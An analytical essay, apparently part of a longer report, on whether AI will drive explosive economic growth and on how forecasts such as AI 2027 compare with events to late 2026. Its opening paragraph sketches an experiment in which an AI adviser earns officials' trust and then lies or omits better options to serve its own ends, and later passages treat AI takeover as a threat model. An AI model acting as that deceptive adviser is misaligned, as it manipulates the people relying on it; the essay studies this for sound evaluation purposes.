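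To test LeCun's claim properly, researchers would need manipulators that know about the filter and have practised getting past it. They could also give experienced officials an AI adviser for several months of simulated decisions. The adviser would give good advice until the officials trusted it, then recommend something that served its own ends. Half the officials would also have a second assistant from a different company. The adviser should lie to some officials and mislead others by leaving out better options, because a filter that caught only lies would protect people from scams but not from Agent-5.

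## Whether AI will make the economy grow much faster

The robot economy in AI 2027 doubles in about a year. Over the past century, income per person in the United States has taken about 35 years to double.

AI's effect on growth depends partly on how millions of firms and workers turn it into goods and services. Economists have studied that process for electricity, cars and computers, though they know no more than anyone else about what AI models will be able to do in 2030. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Workers' productivity has not risen in proportion, and US growth stayed near 2% a year throughout, so someone who foresaw the advance in computers in 1970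 could easily have been wrong about its effect on the economy.

The historical record is weaker evidence about AI that could replace people altogether, because every economy in it needed people for much of its work.

### When output can buy workers

An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't add workers the same way. Each extra machine is therefore less useful than the last, because there are fewer people available to run it. AI and robots that could do every job would remove this limit, because building more of them would also add workers.

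Suppose a robot produces as much in a year as it costs to build, and a fifth of all robots wear out each year. If an economy of such robots reinvests half its output, it adds 50% to its stock of robots each year, loses 20% and grows by 30%. If better designs double what each robot produces, the same economy grows by 80% a year. For the economy to double every year, as in AI 2027, each robot would have to produce 2.4 times its cost in a year, paying for itself in five months.

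The robots and AIs can produce the better designs themselves. As their numbers grow, they do more research, which makes each of them more productive, so the growth rate itself rises. A similar loop may have operated in the past. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth was roughly proportional to population size over the last million years. More people came up with more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, but a company that gets richer can buy more AI workers.

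In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that economic models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They thought explosive growth by 2100 was only about as likely as not, even if automation were almost complete, because regulation, physical limits or trouble in making AI reliable could hold growth back.

### The slowest task

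Most economists who doubt explosive growth doubt that machines will soon do every job. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to "weak links", tasks that limit total output because more of something else can't make up for a shortfall in them. For example, a hospital with too few nurses can't make up for the shortage with instant diagnoses.

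How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one task with another. If a task's price rises 1% relative to other tasks and its relative use falls 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. An economy with an elasticity of zero needs tasks in fixed proportions, while no task is essential if the elasticity is one or above.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on each task. Average speed over two equal distances is calculated the same way, so someone who walks half a journey at 5 km/h and covers the other half instantly still averages only 10 km/h.

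Suppose each task starts at one unit, AI makes half of them free and unlimited, and the amount of labour on each remaining task stays the same. Output becomes

1/(½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 2

So making half of all work free only doubles output. Spread over ten years, that adds about 7% a year to growth. This is several times the usual US rate, but the extra growth ends once the change is complete.

This result depends a good deal on keeping labour fixed. If everyone whose old task became free moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, each of those tasks would get twice as much labour. Output would quadruple, adding about 15% a year over the decade. In practice, some people would move and others would be out of work or bad at their new jobs.

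The answer changes much more if AI takes over the remaining tasks too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, prefer a lower elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links stronger. The table shows both, again with labour on the remaining tasks fixed. (If *s* is the share of tasks that become free and σ the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).)

| Tasks that become free | Output at 0.5 | Added growth over ten years | Output at 0.3 | Added growth over ten years |
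|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% a year | 1.3 times | 3% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% a year | 2.7 times | 10% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% a year | 7 times | 22% a year |
| 100% | No limit from weak links | | No limit from weak links | |

At 0.5, output doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. So growth can be fast despite weak links, as long as AI keeps removing them quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues with this result, and Tadepalli found a similar condition for AI research. But if people must always do 5% of tasks, output at 0.5 can rise at most twentyfold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume that rate is about 0.5% a year.

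Nobody knows the right elasticity of substitution for work that AI might do, and published estimates fall on both sides of one. If AI made free a set of cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 but would more than triple at 0.75.

Which tasks remain also matters. Jones and Tonetti list running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night among the tasks that people will probably keep for decades. These could hold back the output that families care about, but a robot industry doesn't need kindergartens to build more robots. Total output could therefore grow slowly by the standards of AI 2027 while the robot industry, the part that matters most for a takeover, grows fast. The weak links that would prevent that fast growth are in mining, construction and repair.

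The historical evidence for weak links is also evidence for the power of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth by 2023. In their account, growth came mostly from moving work from people to machines. People improve slowly, while machines' productivity at each task rose at least three percentage points a year faster. The estimate is rough because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. Assuming an elasticity of 0.1 also reduces it to 57%. If the estimate is approximately right, growth was steady because automation was steady, and much faster automation would raise growth.

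### What the forecasts assume

A simple way to estimate AI's effect over a few years is to multiply four numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, gives an example in which labour earns 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of the tasks people do, and it actually does 40% of that work. AI also cuts the cost of each piece of work it does by about 36%, which enters the calculation as 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Output rises by more than that, because firms also invest in more computers and other equipment.

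In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made an estimate of this kind with cautious inputs and found that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). He thought that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. That view was defensible in early 2024, but it is a poor guide to models that complete a day's programming on their own.

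Korinek and colleagues put three sets of inputs through one model of the US economy. The results are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work AI does | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
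| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues give these scenarios no probabilities, and the scenarios differ mostly because of their assumptions about AI. The scenarios do show that weak links alone don't rule out very fast growth for a few years. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5, and Charles Jones, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the paper on weak links. At 15% growth, the economy would still take five years to double, about five times as long as in AI 2027.

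Growth could exceed the extreme scenario, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and most of the feedback from research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI would probably drive this scenario, but the model doesn't simulate that process and includes its results only through the assumed gain on each task. The model does include faster discovery of ideas, but this makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) notes that the scenarios also leave out recessions, opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI. Such opposition seems likely in the extreme case, where almost 18% of workers from office and professional jobs are unemployed and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

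Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model includes more of the feedback. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. This makes GATE better suited to studying a takeoff, but its results depend heavily on the computing power needed to automate a given share of work, which nobody has measured.

In Jones and Tonetti's longer-range projections, growth in income per person rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in US business since 1950. In their other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are already too early. One critic, Bayesian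 Investor, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

In the most systematic survey of economists, from the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of US economic growth, both overall and assuming "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table gives the median forecasts.

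| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% would be high for today's United States, but the country grew faster than that in the two decades after 1950. The economists expected so little mainly because new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

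The economists' forecast for rapid progress looks low even if weak links hold growth back a lot. It adds about 1.4 percentage points to the usual 2% annual growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, that is roughly what we would get if a little over half of all tasks became free by 2050. The economists must therefore expect people to keep doing many tasks for two decades after machines can do them. That is possible where law or custom protects a job, but firms would have a strong reason to adopt cheap, reliable robots.

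The economists were far from certain. Each gave a "high" forecast that they thought growth had a one in ten chance of exceeding, and the median of these forecasts was 7% for the late 2040s. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would improve.

### The economy in late 2026

AI has so far affected the US economy mainly through spending on data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that this spending will average about 3.6% of US output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took in their day.

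The effect on output has been much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that by the third quarter of 2026, data-centre building had raised US output by a total of only about 0.3% since the boom began in mid-2024. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards US output. Higher interest rates also held back other investment, such as housing. Including the stock-market boom, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimate to 0.6%.

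Furman calls this "just one model", and an even higher import share would lower the figure. The estimate also excludes any gain from using AI. A data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it, so we can't infer how productive AI will be from the size of the boom or its small effect.

AI use is spreading, but unevenly. About 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and a quarter did according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms still used AI very little or not at all. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. That share includes companies where the effect is tiny.

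Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise national productivity. One Stanford expert thinks the doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 marks the start of a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Furman sees small signs of an effect but considers them debatable.

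The harvest idea comes from the "productivity J-curve". When firms adopt a major technology, they first spend time retraining staff and reorganising work, which costs money and produces little measured output. Productivity can therefore stall or dip before it rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, uses the curve to explain why productivity need not rise during the transition even as the technology improves. The explanation is reasonable, but it also fits a technology that never delivers the later gains, so a flat period isn't evidence that a boom is coming.

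Investors are behaving as if AI will bring large economic gains. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on investment in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter estimate that the planned increases in investment make sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. They also warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Investors had similar hopes for railways and optical fibre, and many lost their money even though the technologies succeeded.

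### What would be an early sign

Weak growth in 2026 is roughly consistent with all three of Anthropic's scenarios. They start from the same level of AI use in the middle of the year, and their estimates of output before then differ by only a few tenths of a percent. Korinek and colleagues conclude that today's small effects are compatible with both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one.

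Weak growth is even less informative about AI 2027, where research inside one company speeds up long before robots transform industry. A dangerous system could exist while output is still growing at 2%. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its harms sooner. AI has to strengthen nearly every link to make the economy grow much faster, but using it to break just one, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

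The share of work that AI does should separate the scenarios before 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can affect 14% of US work and does a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Their formulas imply the following path:

| Share of all tasks AI does | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

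If AI's share of work triples by mid-2027, the modest scenario will look much less likely. A recession could hide an early rise in output, as Brown reports, but it would be less likely to hide such a large change in how people work. The starting figure is rough because it comes from surveys of firms and records of how people use Claude, so economists would need to measure the change the same way each year.

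Even a rapid rise would be evidence only of a fast transition in office work. Better evidence about the robot economy of AI 2027 would be how quickly a robot pays for itself and how much human labour it takes to build another. Wages would also be informative, since in Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay outside office and professional work ends up 34% higher than it would be without AI because electricians and carers have become the bottleneck. If electricians' wages were soaring while AI took over office work, weak links would be holding the economy back. If robots then began doing electricians' work cheaply, and those wages fell while output kept accelerating, the main economic argument against explosive growth would be failing.

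## How the scenarios compare with events so far

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so readers can now check its first twenty months against events. People who have done so used different methods and got different answers. Most found events somewhat behind the story until November 2026, when events turned out to be ahead of it on one of its most important numbers.

### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed grading is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the scenario's own writers. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the leading company's valuation in the story reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted.

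The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%. To get this figure, the team averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the team didn't want one subject to count for almost half. Those seven also tend to succeed or fail together, since all of them do well if investors invest heavily in data centres, so they provide much less evidence than seven unrelated predictions would.

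| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

(The figures for September 2026 come from Todd.)

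One grade depended on which version of the prediction the team used. The length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that fits the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the team had shared online. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticized that curve, among other things.

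An outside reader used a simpler method and got a more favourable result. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the story had therefore taken six months, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. The reader warned that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

The team revised its 65% to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated 70–90% the following month. By then the team had dropped some old predictions, including the 2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst. Its biggest miss was how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. One of the forecasters suggested leaving this out too, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That makes sense for estimating speed, but deciding which predictions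 count after seeing the results can unintentionally raise the average, even when a team has earlier chosen the harsher of two averages.

The story's section on mid-2026 was less accurate than the one before it. It has the Chinese government merging China's AI projects and putting enormous resources into them, and the team thinks it would have heard by now if this had happened. The story was about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind the best American ones.

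An independent tracker follows 53 of the story's predictions. Its author uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each change of verdict by hand. In April 2026 it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, together 51% of the total. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. Of the 31 predictions with a clear verdict, 87% were on track or better. According to the tracker, predictions about security and government were coming true early, while most of those about AI's capabilities were late.

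Some events match the scenarios only loosely. In AI 2027, the leading company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop certain limits on its AI. A judge later blocked the decision. In both cases a commitment to safety looks like disloyalty, but the fictional company purges its staff while working closely with the government, whereas the real government tried to cut off Anthropic. A strict grader would count this as a miss. FutureSearch admits that it's hard to measure how accurate a story is. It had contributed the most cautious of the original forecasts for superhuman coding, and moved its date only from 2032 to 2031.

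### Older scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "What 2026 Looks Like", has had longer to go wrong. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from its first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% to 50% and then 44%. The samples are small, but one would expect a decline because each year of a story builds on the one before. The grader considered the overall pace accurate and was particularly impressed that Kokotajlo had roughly predicted how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use.

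Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" reached its second anniversary in June 2026. One scorecard rated three of its eight main predictions as on track: models overtaking college graduates at knowledge work, steady growth in computing power and algorithms, and a huge rise in investment. Two were still undecided (AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and a US government AI project), and two were too far off to judge. It marked only one wrong, the prediction that open models would fade, because they were just three to six months behind the best closed ones. That prediction was right, though, if Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay closed.

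A verdict can also depend on when the evaluation is made. An evaluation in March 2026 called revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. That fulfils the prediction only if it was about the whole industry rather than one company.

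In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) credits the essay with foreseeing that AI would soon master GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best model had scored 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote, and by May 2026 the top score was 94%. Dubach counts eight technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight political ones as false, and concludes that a story with dates predicts trends in computing and investment well but elections and coalitions badly. The AI 2027 team's mistake about China fits this pattern. The early successes on government that the tracker records don't, but that may only be because the graders chose different items.

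Forecasters who write down separate predictions avoid some of these problems. In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one that year and 20% for the harder one. By August, as Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but was nowhere near organising a wedding on its own. Overall, AI was passing the milestones 30–50% faster than Cotra had expected.

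Cotra warns that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can handle programming tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle on METR's usual tests. Its author had expected a fourfold gap. Scorecards need checkable predictions, so they may overstate how capable AI is at work where success is hard to define.

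### Why early successes count for less

Even if everything AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and early 2026 came true, that would be little evidence that its takeoff will happen. The scenario mostly extends existing trends until the end of 2026, and many people who doubt the takeoff also expected those trends to continue.

Suppose a reader gives the takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks the early predictions had a 60% chance of coming true if a takeoff is coming and a 50% chance if progress continues at its usual pace. If those predictions come true, the reader's estimate of the takeoff should rise only to about 23%.

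Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is much more informative, because people disagreed about what the result would be. In AI 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic progress to 1.9 times its usual rate by the end of 2026. In the February and August gradings, this was one of the areas furthest behind the scenario, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

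### How the dates moved

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. The table shows Kokotajlo's median estimates. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and it comes before a superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
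| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Ten months later, the harder milestone was expected about two years before the date Kokotajlo had given for the easier one.

The new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) was one reason for the later dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the first move back to earlier dates. METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as Kokotajlo had estimated. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one. At a doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

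By August the team had three ways to predict when the automated coder would arrive: from the time horizon, from the speedup that AI gives programmers, and from the revenue of AI companies. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, and he noted that running AI 2027 at 75% speed gave a similar date, mid-2027. But one person had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the team admitted that it might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views.

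METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues combined the doubled pace with METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). This put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of AI 2027, although the 1.7 covers all AI progress and so isn't directly comparable with the story's 1.9 for algorithms. On 10 November, every forecaster in the group said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which can do all office and professional work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

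### What a miss this large means

In August, the probability of such a large speedup by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. A single surprise doesn't prove that a model is broken, since about one in 25 events with a 4% chance should happen, but this one matters more because the whole forecast depends on the size of the speedup.

Suppose a reader was 80% sure the model was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, there was a 30% chance of a speedup this large. If METR's measurement is right, the reader's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. But the measurement could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the total speedup were only 1.3, and in that case AI's share would be about 1.2, close to what some researchers had expected.

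If a model is wrong, a new forecast isn't necessarily more trustworthy because it predicts faster progress. The team now believes that its first model was too fast, and its second turned out to be too slow within a year. One bad input can also matter more than several good ones. According to a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, earlier models by Cotra and Tom Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year gives less than a fourfold improvement, while 200% gives more than a 240-fold improvement.

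Lifland and colleagues tried several methods for the new forecast. In one, they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and half reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's runs had matched, so this date came from the extreme end of the results of a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these results depend on recent data from a single company, so they support one another less than they seem to. The team looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

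The miss should make people less sure of any date, but it counts more against confident sceptics than against the AI Futures Project, because someone who thought AI would hardly speed up research before 2030 gave the result an even lower probability than Kokotajlo did. Mowshowitz thinks many people were just catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

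Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the new forecasts go too far. The AI Futures Project treats getting from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as a matter of more AI research. Many people who forecast later dates expect the delay to come in that step, for example because data about other kinds of work are hard to collect, so evidence about research inside an AI company should not change their minds about it. This is the strongest objection to the 35–65% forecast, though it gives much less reason to doubt that AI will take over AI research in 2027.

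Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. If it made them seven times faster, the company should be willing to lose 98% of them before giving up its AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli takes this to mean a speedup of about 1.3, but that is the gain over GPT-5.2, so the gain over having no AI must be larger.

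### Which forecasters did best

Todd's comparison of forecasters includes the following results. The first two forecasts are Todd's own, which were more optimistic than most.

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
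| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

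The same pattern appeared in an older forecasting tournament. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not help much in forecasting a technology that improves this fast.

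Some forecasts have been accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were close to the results. Todd notes that forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment or the size of the economy so far, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes time.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. But the dates for their boldest predictions have not arrived yet, and they could still be badly wrong about superintelligence even if they have been nearly right about the next product. For example, Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what that phrase meant before the prediction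 could be tested.

Outside the companies, most experts still expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI did arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Combined with the 80% chance, the experts' dates imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and about 40% by 2050.

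The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of more capable AI before 2028, provided nobody slows down. The expert panel answered before METR's report, and the panel's short-term forecasts were already out of date when the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours in early May.

The panel could still be right about 2050. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires.
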